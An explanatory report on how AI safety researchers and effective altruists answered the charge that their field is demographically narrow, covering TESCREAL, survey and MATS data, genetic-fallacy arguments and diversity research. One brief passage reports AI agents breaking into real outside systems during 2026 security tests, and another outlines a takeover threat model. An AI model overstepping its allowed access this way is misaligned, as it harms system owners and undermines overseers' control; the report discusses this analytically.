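# How AI safety researchers and effective altruists answered the demographic critique

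## What the critics charge, and who is in the field

The demographic critique of AI safety is the charge that people who worry about AI wiping out humanity are mostly white, male, well-off and close to Silicon Valley, and that this partly explains why they worry about it. AI safety researchers and effective altruists have replied that an argument's merit doesn't depend on who makes it, that their field can recruit more widely without changing its aims, and that work on one kind of harm need not take away from work on another.

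In this report, AI safety means the research community concerned mainly with catastrophic or existential risk from advanced AI. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Much of the field's technical work is called alignment, which means getting an AI system to do what people want. AI ethics means the research community concerned mainly with present harms such as bias, surveillance and exploited labour. Effective altruism, or EA, is a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. It has been a large source of AI safety's people and money, though its members also give to global health and animal welfare. They do much of their arguing on the EA Forum, a public website.

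The labels "AI safety" and "AI ethics" overlap. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) point out that effective altruism is a position in ethics, and that biased police software is a safety issue for the people it misjudges. They date the public quarrel between the two research communities to March 2023, though tensions began some years earlier. That month the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI labs to pause the training of any system more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. A group of researchers who also work on the risks of AI objected strongly, saying that the letter focused on speculative dangers and ignored harms the industry was already causing.

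### The charge as its authors make it

Timnit Gebru had already made the case in a November 2022 Wired essay, "Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'". Gebru is a computer scientist who co-founded Black in AI and says Google fired her over concerns she had raised about language models. She made the case again in a public conversation with the philosopher Émile P. Torres, a former insider of the movement, which Truthdig published as *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a hoped-for machine that could do any intellectual task a person can.

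Gebru recalls hearing, more than a decade before, that AI was the most important problem anyone could work on, because even a tiny chance of extinction outweighs everything else. She thought this was ridiculous, but the people who believed it were on the fringe and she could avoid them. Then they began to found and fund the leading companies. When OpenAI announced itself as humanity's protector, she saw "Saviorism by this really homogeneous group of people". She also says these people dismiss present harms while helping to build the companies that cause them.

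Gebru and Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for a milieu made up of transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to remake the human organism with technology, and extropianism was their first organised movement, in the early 1990s. Singularitarians expect a machine that improves itself until it far exceeds human intelligence. Cosmists want to colonise space and re-engineer the universe. Rationalism here refers to a community that tries to train itself to reason better, not to the philosophy of Descartes. Longtermism, as Torres defines it, is the view that the value of what people do now depends almost entirely on its effects in the far future.

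There is arithmetic behind that last view, and it matters for the critique. Torres cites an estimate that 10^58 people could live in the reachable universe, against 1.3 billion people now in multidimensional poverty. If everyone counts equally and the aim is to benefit as many people as possible, the poor of today all but vanish from the sum. (Many longtermists hold something milder. Bristow and colleagues gloss longtermism loosely as giving a person in the far future the same moral weight as a person alive now, which does not by itself tell anyone where to spend money.)

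The fullest statement of the critique is Gebru and Torres's 2024 paper in the journal First Monday. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, the page where Gebru's institute presents the paper, traces the thinking behind much of the push for AGI to "the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century". Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises the steps. The first eugenicists, following Francis Galton, tried to improve the "human stock" by controlling who had children. Twentieth-century eugenicists then developed transhumanism. By the 1990s genetic engineering had made it conceivable to alter people within a single generation, and a second wave of eugenics formed around that prospect. Gebru and Torres say the TESCREAL movements exemplify this second wave, and that it kept the prejudices of the first. As evidence they cite quotations from leading figures, expressions of support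 for Charles Murray (an author notorious for his writing on race and intelligence), and a preoccupation with IQ. They grant that not everyone who wants to build AGI holds these views, but maintain that the views drive the race to build it.

### Four claims that need different answers

The critique is hard to answer as a whole because it combines at least four claims, and a good reply to one can leave the others unanswered.

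One charge is that comfortable people overlook harms that never touch them. Bristow and colleagues cite the linguist Emily Bender, who argues that elites focus on extinction because AI will probably not hurt them until it has hurt everybody else. Gebru gives the example of Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI. When CNN asked him about her worries over language models, he called them, by her account, minuscule next to his own. Testing the charge requires evidence on whether fear of extinction fades outside the group and whether people inside it really ignore present harms.

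Torres's arithmetic suggests a rival explanation, though. Anyone who accepts that sum will rank present harms low, whatever their sex, colour or income. If the doctrine is the cause, changing who holds it would not help much, unless people from other backgrounds are less likely to accept it. Torres gives three reasons for leaving longtermism, only one of them demographic. They began to read scholars who were not white men, and the techno-utopian picture came to look impoverished. They also found the arguments in population ethics (the part of philosophy that deals with how many people there should be) weaker than claimed, and the history of utopian movements that turned violent alarmed them.

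A uniform group may also reason worse, even about dangers that threaten everybody. People who share the same training, a few elite universities and a social background will tend to make the same mistakes, and nobody in the group is in a position to notice them. Some effective altruists have made this criticism of their own movement. Answering it requires evidence about how mixed and uniform groups perform on questions of this sort, and the critics would strengthen their case by naming an error in AI safety that a more varied group would have caught.

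Agreement from outsiders should carry some weight. Torres remembers how hard it was, years ago, to interest Hinton and his fellow pioneer Yoshua Bengio in superintelligence. Both later came to share the worry, and Gebru says neither belonged to the TESCREAL world. Their change of mind is what one would expect if the argument had merits that people outside the original circle could recognise, but Gebru sees a "secular religion" winning converts. Since the change fits both explanations, the only way to judge between them is to examine the reasons the two men gave.

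The claim about descent combines a claim about where ideas came from with a claim that eugenic attitudes persist, and critics and defenders both tend to blur the two. The first is a question for historians, and whether an idea's origin has any bearing on its truth is a question of logic. Bristow and colleagues write that a field can have objectionable origins and grow in a valuable direction, or the reverse. The second claim is about living people. DAIR describes racism, classism, ableism and sexism as still "widespread" in the movement to build AGI. Ugly quotations, even from prominent people, show that such attitudes exist but not how common they are. The label "TESCREAL" is also disputed. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, describes a loosely connected group of beliefs popular in Silicon Valley and asks whether putting one name on them is informative.

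Critics also object that a small group has no right to set priorities for everyone. Gebru focuses on money, arguing that longtermism suits billionaires because it asks them to direct their wealth and intellect at saving humanity, rather than give up that wealth to people who need it now. Even if safety researchers were right on every point of fact, their critics could still ask who gave them the job. A reply would have to address procedure, including public consent and the role of elected governments, or show that the group has less power than the critics suppose.

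The dispute is about values as well as facts. Bristow and colleagues describe the outlook of AI safety as mainly utilitarian, aimed at the interests of the greatest number, including future generations. They describe the outlook of AI ethics as egalitarian or prioritarian, which means giving extra weight to those who are worst off. They allow that differences in background and privilege may partly explain the split. If so, better data on the size of the risks would not fully settle the dispute.

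### Who works in the field

The starkest figure on the field's gender balance comes from AE Studio, a for-profit company that also does alignment research. In April 2024 it launched a survey of about 125 alignment researchers, in which men outnumbered women almost nine to one (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024, *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*). In a parallel survey of about 250 effective altruists who did not do technical alignment work, the ratio was roughly two to one. AE Studio found its respondents by posting online forms on the EA Forum and on LessWrong, the rationalists' discussion site, and gave $40 to charity for every eligible reply.

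Both samples therefore consist of volunteers who read those forums. Someone who works on AI safety at a university and has never opened LessWrong is probably missing, which could make the field look more like its stereotype than it is. Still, about four in five respondents had funding for their work, some worked at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and 18% said they led or helped to lead an alignment organisation. The small sample is a more serious limit, because a ratio of nine men to one woman among 125 people leaves only about a dozen women. AE Studio reported that women leaned more towards coexistence with AI systems and less towards controlling them. The critics would predict such a difference, but a dozen answers are weak evidence for it.

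The survey also covered only technical researchers, and women seem to be better represented in AI governance, the part of AI safety that deals with policy and institutions. Newer and larger counts come from MATS, a research fellowship that places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each round and is a common way into the field. MATS's *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* reports the gender of everyone who completed an application and answered the gender question, over four rounds ending in summer 2026. The pass rates are for applicants who met the mentors' standard.

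| MATS round | Men | Women | Non-binary | Women's share | Men who passed | Women who passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 377 | 126 | 14 | 24% | 8.2% | 11.1% |
| 8.0 | 597 | 228 | 20 | 27% | 7.0% | 5.3% |
| 9.0 | 484 | 205 | 11 | 29% | 9.3% | 10.2% |
| 10.0 (summer 2026) | 918 | 430 | 25 | 31% | 8.3% | 7.0% |

There were about two men for each woman among the latest applicants, and women passed at much the same rate as men; the differences in each round could be due to chance. This doesn't show that the field's ratio fell from AE Studio's figure of nine to one to two to one in two years, because applicants are not yet part of the field. The imbalance was also greater among senior people at MATS, which in the winter of 2023–24 had four men to each woman among its fellows and twelve to one among the mentors who supervised them.

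The data on race are weaker. MATS asked about it but draws no firm conclusion, because the groups were small and many answers were missing from one round. The fuller figures describe effective altruists in general. In the 2024 EA Survey, which had 2,078 respondents, 75% identified as white, down from 83% in 2018, and about 10% as Asian. Men made up 69%. Of the respondents, 34% lived in the United States, 13.5% in the United Kingdom, 32% elsewhere in Europe and 20% in the rest of the world. About 7% lived in low- and middle-income countries. The sample can't be checked against the movement's true make-up, which nobody knows.

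The "mostly white and male" part of the stereotype is correct. "Close to Silicon Valley" fits the companies and the donors better than the members, of whom fewer than 6% lived in the San Francisco Bay Area, slightly fewer than in London. "Well-off" is a guess because the survey did not cover income, though nearly 30% of those who named a university had attended one of the world's top 25, which is slight evidence for it. Whether 75% white counts as narrow depends on the comparison. That share is not far from the general population's in some of the countries where respondents live, but it is very far from the world's. The world is the right comparison for the claim about authority, because AI safety researchers say they want to protect humanity as a whole.

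None of these surveys was designed to count AI ethics researchers, so they can't be used to compare the two communities. The line between the communities is blurred in any case. Bristow and colleagues call the picture of two opposed camps a caricature. People on both sides distrust technology companies' commitment to responsible AI, want regulation and support many of the same proposals. Many people hold combinations of views that fit neither stereotype, for instance on whether to release powerful models openly or whether AI companies have gathered an undemocratic amount of power. The political left and right, and many demographic groups, all include people who fear uncontrollable AI and people who doubt the danger. Bristow and colleagues think the two communities' disagreement is arguably about probability, specifically how likely it is that anyone will soon be able to build autonomous agents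 that nobody can control.

Effective altruists misjudge their own movement's priorities. AE Studio asked its EA respondents to rate causes and then to predict how other effective altruists would rate them. Respondents rated global health and animal welfare as more promising and endorsed AI risk less strongly, but they expected other effective altruists to put AI risk and existential risk on top. Funding has matched the predictions more closely than the actual ratings, and AE Studio attributed this to the priorities of large funders such as Open Philanthropy. A critic who wants to know who sets the agenda would learn more from grant lists than from a head count of members.

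## The reply that an argument must be judged apart from its author

Several defenders of AI safety think the demographic critique commits the genetic fallacy, the error of judging a claim true or false solely because of where it came from. An unrepresentative group can still be right, so these defenders ask for object-level arguments, which address whether AI might really kill everyone rather than who says it might.

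### The demand for object-level arguments

A commenter on the EA Forum bluntly asked critics for object-level arguments. The comment appears under *Excerpts from "Doing EA Better" on x-risk methodology*, a post that reprints parts of a long critique of effective altruism, including the complaint that a small, like-minded group chose the movement's priorities. The commenter, who ranks AI above every other existential risk, lists several things that are not object-level arguments, including "You are a homogeneous group," "You are biased," and the jibe that the movement takes a writer of Harry Potter fan fiction too seriously. (The writer is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for more than twenty years that AI could kill everyone.) In the commenter's view, a useful critic would show that the chance of AI killing all of humanity this century is tiny, below 2% for example, or that the risk is real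 but nobody can reduce it.

The commenter admits they may be biased, but doesn't see why anyone should therefore "completely dismiss" a belief about how neural networks behave. A critic can agree with that and still ask whether to trust the belief somewhat less.

The main answer in the thread was that the commenter wanted critics to work inside the framework they were criticising, which uses numerical probabilities and divides danger into separate risks. People who start from a different approach may reach different conclusions about what matters most and what to do. For example, someone suggested that researchers who study society's vulnerabilities, and not only hazards such as AGI and engineered pandemics, might find a vulnerability more pressing than AI. The commenter was happy to count that as an object-level argument, provided the critic names the vulnerability.

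That is a fair condition for anyone who wants to change a ranking today, but it is less fair to a critic who complains that nobody has looked. The critic can have good grounds for calling a search too narrow before anyone knows what a wider one would find.

Another forum user offered AI ethicists between $20 and $100 for object-level reasons to think that stopping AI from wiping out humanity is not a real or important problem. The user aimed the offer at people at Gebru's institute, DAIR, and people who co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots", a paper by Gebru, Bender and others that criticised large language models. The user promised the full $100 to four people, including Gebru and Bender. The arguments didn't have to persuade anybody, and a link to something already published would do.

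Torres, the only claimant the poster recorded, responded by recommending their own book, and the poster promised to judge it once a library copy became available. Another user then pointed out that Torres disagrees mainly with longtermism and already thinks the problem is real and important, which is the claim the bounty asked people to refute. The poster apologised and corrected the post.

This counts against the demand, because it shows that a person can believe in the danger and still object to the field that works on it. The others' silence is weak evidence that they had nothing to say. The poster acknowledged that they might have written up their arguments elsewhere, and a hundred dollars from a stranger on a rival movement's website was a small incentive.

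### Cults, manners and consistency

Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing theorist at the University of Texas at Austin, was new to the dispute. He took leave in 2022 to work on AI safety at OpenAI, and between November 2022 and March 2023 he wrote a series of blog posts about the field and its critics. The main texts of these posts don't discuss the race or sex of AI safety researchers. The closest he comes is a joke about academic colleagues who would go on laughing at "the Silicon Valley nerds" while a Terminator reassembled itself in front of them. His posts are relevant because they address related criticisms that also focus more on the people who hold a belief than on the belief itself.

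In *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, Aaronson told his student audience that the AI ethics and AI alignment communities "despise each other" and that each thinks the other is missing the point. He added that the ethics people are almost all on the political left, while alignment people are often centrists or libertarians, and that this political difference surely feeds the hostility. He applies this social explanation to both sides and doesn't use it to decide who is right.

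*Reform AI Alignment* answers the charge that alignment is a religion, with prophets, scriptures and an end-times prophecy. It grants that the charge has some truth in it, but replies that technological progress happens whether or not anyone believes in it. Aeroplanes, for example, resemble the old dream of Icarus, but they exist. The AI systems of 2022 existed too, and it argues that their successors were already certain to change civilisation at least as much as the internet had.

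This is a sound reply to the comparison with religion, because a list of resemblances can't show that a prediction is false. But it establishes less than the alignment community believes. Critics call the prophecy of doom religious, and the existence of a good chatbot doesn't confirm that prophecy. Aaronson acknowledged the limit, immediately adding that none of this means future AIs will turn the earth into paperclips.

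Aaronson also answered, half-jokingly, that if alignment is a religion, it is now big enough to have a Reform branch alongside the Orthodox one led by Yudkowsky. The Reform branch wants to win over the public and mainstream science, tests its ideas on existing systems, and worries as much about bad people with powerful AI as about AI with bad goals. This is some evidence that people in the field disagree, even if they come from similar backgrounds. One reader complained that Aaronson should have focused on "the object level problem rather than the social dynamics", which applies the forum commenter's rule to a defender of the field.

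Yudkowsky himself is part of what puts people off. In *Should GPT exist?*, from February 2023, Aaronson wrote that however "weird or annoying or hubristic" anyone finds Yudkowsky and the other rationalists, they deserve lasting credit for showing what it looks like to take the doom scenario seriously. He apologised for having been too dismissive of it. Aaronson separated the argument from the man, as the reply requires, but did not agree with Yudkowsky. A few weeks later he put the chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction at about 2%, with a similar or higher chance that it would play a central part in saving humanity.

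He gave that figure in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, where he also traces his calm to his childhood. Bullies tormented him for being clever and school officials held him back, so when friends urge him to fear an alien mind because it is so much smarter, he feels they are asking him to act like the bullies. He calls this an emotional answer to an emotional question. He also gives reasons based on how intelligence and goals are related. The bullying explains where his calm came from, but readers still have to examine those reasons to judge whether he is right.

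Aaronson asks critics to be consistent. He could understand the view that GPT is too dangerous to exist because it works so well. He had more trouble understanding people who called it an over-hyped product without common sense and also found it terrifying. In *If AI scaling is to be shut down*, he asked the signatories of the March 2023 open letter whether their reasoning would also have paused the printing press, why they chose six months, how anyone would know when it was safe to resume, and whether they had been ridiculing GPT until about a week earlier. If GPT-4 is dangerous because it is too stupid, he argued, GPT-5 should be smarter and therefore safer, so the labs ought to hurry. Yudkowsky, who wanted a complete shutdown, could answer all four questions, and Aaronson called his position intellectually consistent, though he did not share it.

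As that last example shows, a consistent position can still be wrong. Critics can also be consistent without believing in superintelligence, because a faulty tool does harm when people rely on it, and a better version may do more harm if people's trust grows faster than its reliability. Alexis Hunt, commenting on the post, gave the example of employers who had used AI for years to screen job applicants, often badly and in ways that worsened existing biases. Hunt saw a case for a pause of about 18 months so governments could write rules for dangers they already knew about.

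Aaronson doesn't always judge arguments apart from their authors either. He detected a "strong undercurrent of contempt for ordinary users" in the "useless but terrifying" view. That is a remark about the critics' attitude, and they could feel such contempt and still be right that many users would be fooled.

### Explaining the critics in return

The Swedish mathematician Häggström (2024) gives the fullest version of the reply in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*. He says the merit of calls to stop talking about extinction depends heavily on whether the risk is real. If it is a "ghost story", as the AI ethicist Meredith Whittaker says, there is a strong case for moving resources elsewhere, but if it is real, attempts to silence the discussion are misguided.

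He then sets out three premises for critics to attack. The first is that it is possible to build a machine vastly better than any human at whatever it takes to seize control of the world. The second is that people could build one in the not-too-distant future. The third is that unless they take care to align its goals with human values, it may develop very different goals and put them ahead of human welfare. Anyone who accepts these premises has accepted most of the case for the risk, so an AI ethicist who dismisses the risk ought to say which premise fails. Häggström finds that they rarely do, and that the counterarguments they do offer "tend to disintegrate upon closer inspection". He cites his October 2023 panel debate with the AI ethicist Virginia Dignum as a typical example.

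He then turns to psychology, reasoning that since AI ethicists persist in their view without good arguments, something else must explain it. He suggests three contributing factors, but warns that this is the most speculative part of his essay. First, speakers who routinely open their talks by dismissing science fiction may come to believe what they say. Second, many AI ethicists, including Gebru and Torres, lean towards identity politics, which interprets social problems as conflicts between privileged and marginalised groups, and a catastrophe that kills everyone equally doesn't fit that interpretation. Third, he says AI safety advocates, his own side, made the danger sound remote by talking about trillions of future people when they could simply have said that everyone now alive might die.

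He doesn't break his own rule in the crudest way, because he argues for the risk before he explains the doubters, and his premises would be no weaker if his psychological explanation were entirely wrong. His step from the argument to the explanation is the problem, because one debate in which he took part is thin evidence about what a whole field can or can't argue. Critics may also have ordinary reasons for not rebutting a case point by point. Some may think the burden of proof lies with people who predict something unprecedented, and others may reject the framing, as people who replied on the EA Forum did.

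Häggström's explanation from politics also has the same form as the demographic critique. It uses a social fact about a group to explain why its members can't see something. If that is fair to say about scholars of social justice, it is also fair to say about programmers in San Francisco. But it doesn't show that either group's belief is mistaken. That takes a separate argument, which Häggström at least tries to give.

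Häggström has a stronger objection about a quotation from Geoffrey Hinton. Hinton said that AI replacing humans as the apex intelligence is a more serious threat than bias and discrimination, and added that bias and discrimination are happening now and need urgent attention. Häggström says that Gebru and Torres left out the second part when they quoted Hinton. Any reader can check this, and the missing words are relevant to whether people who fear extinction disregard present harms. Häggström also calls the omission "malicious", which is a guess about motive.

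He also accepts part of Torres's account of the field as a social group. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement on extinction risk but kept racing to develop AI, and for years AI safety researchers hardly dared to suggest slowing it down because they feared looking like Luddites.

Brennan likewise tries to move the quarrel over TESCREAL back to facts, arguing that people who think AI might cause human extinction within 30 years worry more about AI, and people who don't think so worry more about climate change. "The philosophy," Brennan writes, "doesn't really enter into it." On this account, Torres's arithmetic about future generations explains little of the fear, because the people who worry about AI mostly think extinction could come soon and give it a substantial probability, not a one-in-a-billion chance. That is a good reply to the claim that the doctrine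 produces the fear, at least for those who would fear AI for the sake of people now living.

By the end of the article, though, Brennan has changed the diagnosis, saying that the disagreement is "entirely and exclusively" about what utopia should look like and that Torres's critique comes from "a complete rejection of technological progress". Brennan has evidence for this, since Torres has called for slowing or halting innovation and for an end to economic growth, and it is reasonable to ask what would then happen to premature babies who depend on machines. But the objection only answers the parts of the critique that depend on opposing innovation or growth. Someone who favors economic growth can still think that members of a uniform group make the same mistakes. Brennan half agrees, writing that the discussion of humanity's future needs more people who didn't read science fiction obsessively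 at 16.

### When it is reasonable to ask who is speaking

The charge of genetic fallacy is strongest when readers can check an argument for themselves, as they can with Häggström's argument that machines could become more intelligent than people. He reasons that evolution produced human intelligence by a crude local search, and that it would be strange if that search had found the best possible mind. Nothing about Häggström himself makes this argument better or worse.

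Readers can also follow the dispute over goals, in which neither side appeals to anyone's background. Häggström relies on the orthogonality thesis, which says that almost any final goal is compatible with any level of intelligence, and on the claim that nearly every goal gives a capable machine reason to protect itself and acquire resources. Aaronson rejects the thesis in its practical form. He argues that education has, on the whole, improved people's aims as well as their abilities, so a machine that had mastered moral philosophy might well question an order to make paperclips. Häggström answers a similar objection by saying that killing people for paperclips looks wrong to humans because of values they already hold, which a machine need not share.

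In 2026 Anthropic and the independent evaluator METR both reported that AI agents had broken into real outside systems during security tests. The incidents also bear on this premise, because they are evidence that capable agents can act in ways their makers didn't intend, but they don't show that a far stronger system would try to seize control.

The premise about timing is different because most readers can't redo the forecasts. They have to rely on the forecasters' judgement, so it matters how the forecasters came by their opinions. Häggström cites a 2020 forecast that put the median date for transformative AI about three decades away, and then much shorter estimates, which he describes as increasingly the consensus at and around the leading labs. He also remarks that the estimates seem to shrink the closer one gets to San Francisco. People there may know more, or they may have been listening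 to each other.

Suppose a reader gives a claim a 10% chance of being true, which is odds of 1 to 9, and an expert is three times as likely to endorse the claim if it is true as if it is false. Each independent endorsement then triples the odds. Three experts who reached their views independently bring the odds to 27 to 9, or 75%. If two of them copied the third, only one endorsement counts as evidence, and the odds are 3 to 9, or 25%.

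So a critic can give homogeneity a great deal of weight without committing a fallacy. But discovering that experts copied one another only removes support for a claim, without providing evidence against it. The copied endorsements still leave the reader at 25%, above the initial 10%. Even if all three experts would have endorsed the claim whether or not it was true, the reader only returns to 10%. To lower the figure further, a critic needs an argument against the claim itself.

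A critic also has to show that the copying took place. The fact that two people are both white men is poor evidence of it. Much better evidence would be that they learned the subject from the same few writers and work for the same few employers. The same reasoning applies to AI ethicists. If, as Häggström suspects, they dismiss the risk of extinction partly out of habit, a hundred repetitions of "that's just science fiction" may count as only one opinion.

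Before he joined the field, Aaronson had a similar worry about it. In his lecture he said that a science needs either experiments or rigorous mathematics to reveal its mistakes, and that alignment seemed to have neither. Without them, he saw a severe risk of "cult-like dynamics", with researchers working on whatever influential leaders called important. He told the podcaster Daniel Filan (2023) that the early work had looked like "almost a form of theology". He didn't mean this as an insult, since theology has long meant reasoning about a being vastly wiser than oneself. He changed his mind because systems like GPT-3 made it possible to test safety ideas and see them fail, a check that doesn't depend on who the researchers are.

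But experiments only test ideas that somebody thinks to question. Yudkowsky wants AI research stopped, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that delay causes deaths. Yet Brennan observes that they agree, usually without discussing it, that human minds aren't special, that the future will soon become very strange, and that the descendants of human intelligence should spread across the stars. An outsider is more likely to notice such assumptions, and can then argue against them on their merits.

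## The reply that the field should diversify and keep its priorities

Many effective altruists accept the demographic facts and treat them as a recruitment problem. They think the movement's aims are sound, but that it puts off people who would share them and should stop doing so. In the forum thread *On applause lights and costly counters*, a commenter from the research organisation Rethink Priorities called the whiteness and maleness of work on existential risk "a major liability" and wanted to fix it to "further our goal of reducing x-risk".

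Most of this debate is about effective altruism as a whole, and the EA Forum is a poor source on AI safety's inner circle. In *Lack of diversity within EA*, a November 2025 thread, an AI safety researcher and executive wrote that effective altruists in the Bay Area who work on AI mostly no longer post on the forum.

### What the reformers asked for

The longest argument began when the animal advocate Witwicki (2017) published *Why & How to Make Progress on Diversity & Inclusion in EA*. She thought the movement was selecting for people who want to do the most good and also happen to be young, white, male, upper middle class and keen on technology. She also thought capable people who agreed with its philosophy were leaving because they disliked its culture. She proposed less jargon, less hero worship, clear rules on harassment, and hiring based on trial tasks instead of first impressions. She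 didn't ask anyone to give up unusual causes.

Witwicki also wanted the movement's main organisations to hire a diversity officer. She suggested a one-year experiment in which the officer would review job adverts and conference talks and set measurable goals. Julia Wise of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs the movement's conferences, replied that this was essentially her job already. Witwicki thought the work needed more than one part-time role.

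The most worried commenter feared a schism. Others brought up Atheism Plus, an attempt to commit organised atheism to social justice, which left the two sides estranged. One commenter pointed out that big companies and government agencies routinely adopt diversity policies without falling apart, and another replied that organisations usually cope but movements often don't. That may be true, but the commenters cited only a couple of movements as evidence.

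Commenters also argued about the burden of proof. A former hedge fund analyst, nearly forty, recalled watching each year's brilliant recruits make the mistakes he had made, and wanted defenders of the status quo to prove that homogeneity was harmless. Another user agreed that the movement could improve, but said that anyone proposing a specific measure has to show that it's worth doing. This seems right for measures that take a lot of money or work, but cutting jargon takes so little of either that it hardly needs a proof.

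In 2019 a group of anonymous effective altruists wrote a guide to the discussions that drive people like them away, such as debates about whether evolution made women less competent or whether severely disabled people's lives are worth living. In a poll of a Facebook group for women and non-binary effective altruists, 47 of 52 respondents said that such a discussion had ever put them off, and 27 of 51 said they had cut back their involvement as a result. People who had left altogether couldn't vote, and people who felt alienated may have been more likely to join the group. The guide recommends that organisers think about which debates belong in which places, but it doesn't ban any.

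The main objector said he valued his own comfort in a debate only as a means to the truth, and wanted people to trust fellow members more when those members were making sacrifices to help others. Someone replied that this is easier for a person who can walk away from the argument and not meet it again that day. The guide based its advice on two separate beliefs: that equal treatment is worth having for its own sake, and that a movement loses some of its best minds when it alienates people.

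Cremer (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, focused more on funding than on manners. She and Luke Kemp had written a paper criticising the "techno-utopian approach", which they considered the most influential in the study of existential risk. They argued that its moral values shape its analysis, and that some of its conclusions might increase the danger. Cremer reported that senior scholars had tried to stop publication because they feared offending funders. Her proposals included breaking up the big funding bodies, giving members some control over grants, protecting whistle-blowers and bringing in more academic fields.

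Several funders answered in the comments. Will MacAskill, the movement's best-known spokesman, apologised for what the pair had gone through and offered to fund critical work. Someone at Open Philanthropy wrote that whoever had warned them about angry funders "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy". The paper's sharpest critic said it tried to cover too much, made claims without arguing for them, and didn't explain how democratic decisions would include future generations. These complaints are fair, but they don't bear on whether researchers were afraid to publish the paper. Cremer asked readers to judge her arguments separately from the people who made them, and defenders of AI safety ask the same of their critics.

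"Doing EA Better", a long critique from January 2023, put the case most strongly. It described a typical effective altruist, whom it named Sam, and admitted that several of its anonymous authors fitted the description. It argued that hiring and funding favour inexperienced people who share the movement's values over experts who don't. It wanted institutions to select for diversity of discipline, class, race, nationality, gender, philosophy and politics, and to pay critics, including former members, to look for faults. It also argued that trying to consider every viewpoint oneself is no substitute for having people around who hold those viewpoints.

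Some readers found the portrait of Sam insulting. Brennan objected that it ignored the members who don't look like Sam, and that broad political agreement isn't a bad sign if the policies are good. Another commenter thought that anyone looking for different life experience should start with parents, people over 40 and people from very different cultures. The critique responded to the demand for object-level arguments with a claim about evidence rather than with such arguments. It claimed that diversity is one of the main predictors of how well a group thinks.

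### Whether diverse groups perform better

Witwicki had made a similar claim in 2017. She cited Ray's review of the research, *Diversity and team performance* (2017), for the statement that diverse teams are more creative and better at solving problems. A commenter on the forum objected that Ray's overall conclusion was much less favourable. Ray replied that the statement was accurate, but that she had found no clear effect on overall performance, positive or negative.

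Another user checked four of the sources behind the favourable findings. One result had failed to replicate, and a larger study found the opposite. A Forbes article misdescribed the two studies the user looked up. A third source found a small negative link between diversity of background and innovation, which could have been due to chance. The fourth found that cultural diversity could help or hurt. Someone else cited three experiments with 312 people in which the number of women in a group made no difference to its collective intelligence. Witwicki added a note about the dispute to her post.

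A far larger body of evidence now supports Ray's reading. In *The relationship between team diversity and team performance*, Wallrich, Opara and colleagues (2024) combined 2,638 results from 615 reports, which they found by searching in 13 languages. They looked separately at demographic diversity, job-related diversity (such as length of service) and cognitive diversity, which studies mostly measured by education. The average correlation with performance was positive but below 0.1 for all three, meaning that each kind of diversity was associated with less than 1% of the variation in performance.

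The links between diversity and team performance were more positive for complex work and for tasks that need creativity. AI safety research is complex and needs creativity, so diversity may help it a little more than average, though Wallrich and colleagues found few substantial correlations anywhere. The averages also don't support the fear that diversity makes teams worse.

One forum user was puzzled that diversity could improve creativity and problem-solving without improving performance. Wallrich and colleagues describe two theories that could explain this. A mixed team has more knowledge to draw on, but people tend to favour others like themselves, which can cause conflict and poor communication. The two effects may roughly cancel out.

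For forecasts, the benefit can be calculated exactly. When people average their estimates, the squared error of the average equals their average squared error minus the variance of the estimates. Suppose the true figure is 30 and two forecasters both say 20. Their average misses by 10, for a squared error of 100. If someone who says 50 replaces one of them, the new guess is worse, but the average becomes 35 and the squared error falls to 25. If the newcomer says 5 instead, the average falls to 12.5 and the squared error rises to about 306. Disagreement helps when people err in different directions, and a newcomer of any sex or race who also says 20 leaves the error unchanged.

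In *EA Diversity*, Gordon-Brown (2015) warned that different kinds of diversity (of talent, experience, opinion and appearance) bring different benefits, and that a group that gets one often won't get the others.

The meta-analysis has limits as evidence about AI safety. Top management teams supplied 43% of the data, and only 9% of the measures of demographic diversity concerned race or ethnicity. The studies also measured how well teams did their work, so the small average effect doesn't settle the critics' question of whether AI safety has chosen the right work. But it does mean "Doing EA Better" overstated the evidence from research on teams.

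### How much the pool of candidates explains

The "applause lights" thread began with an internship round in existential risk whose best applicants were mostly white men. (An applause light is a statement that wins approval without committing anyone to act.) The post's author wrote that, with a fixed number of places, taking more women and non-white people would mean lowering the bar for them. The commenter from Rethink Priorities replied that doing so is usually illegal in the United States, and asked why the best applicants were white men to begin with.

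The author answered that AI safety recruits from subjects like computer science. If 80% of the students in those subjects are men and 65% are white, most of the best researchers will be white men. The author thought that making the field half women would be extremely difficult, and that changing who studies computer science isn't the job of people who recruit for AI safety.

The argument is sound but explains only part of the gap, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose a field of 100 people draws from a pool of 800 men and 200 women, and 90 of the 100 are men, about the same share as in AE Studio's survey. Then 11.25% of the men in the pool entered the field, compared with 5% of the women, so a woman was 44% as likely to enter as a man. A field that matched the pool would have 20 women. The makeup of the pool therefore explains the drop from an even split of 50 women to 20, but not the further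 drop to 10.

The result depends heavily on the choice of pool. MATS, the research fellowship, puts the share of men at about 80% among software engineers and physicists but only about 60% among mathematicians. If the pool were 60% men, women would enter at 17% of the rate men do.

The commenter from Rethink Priorities accepted that the pool matters, but said that parts of AI safety are less diverse than the pools they draw on, partly for reasons the field could fix. Rethink Priorities had considered aiming to match the diversity of people with science and engineering PhDs, or of the staff at think tanks such as RAND and Brookings. That is a more useful target than half women or the same mix as the last round.

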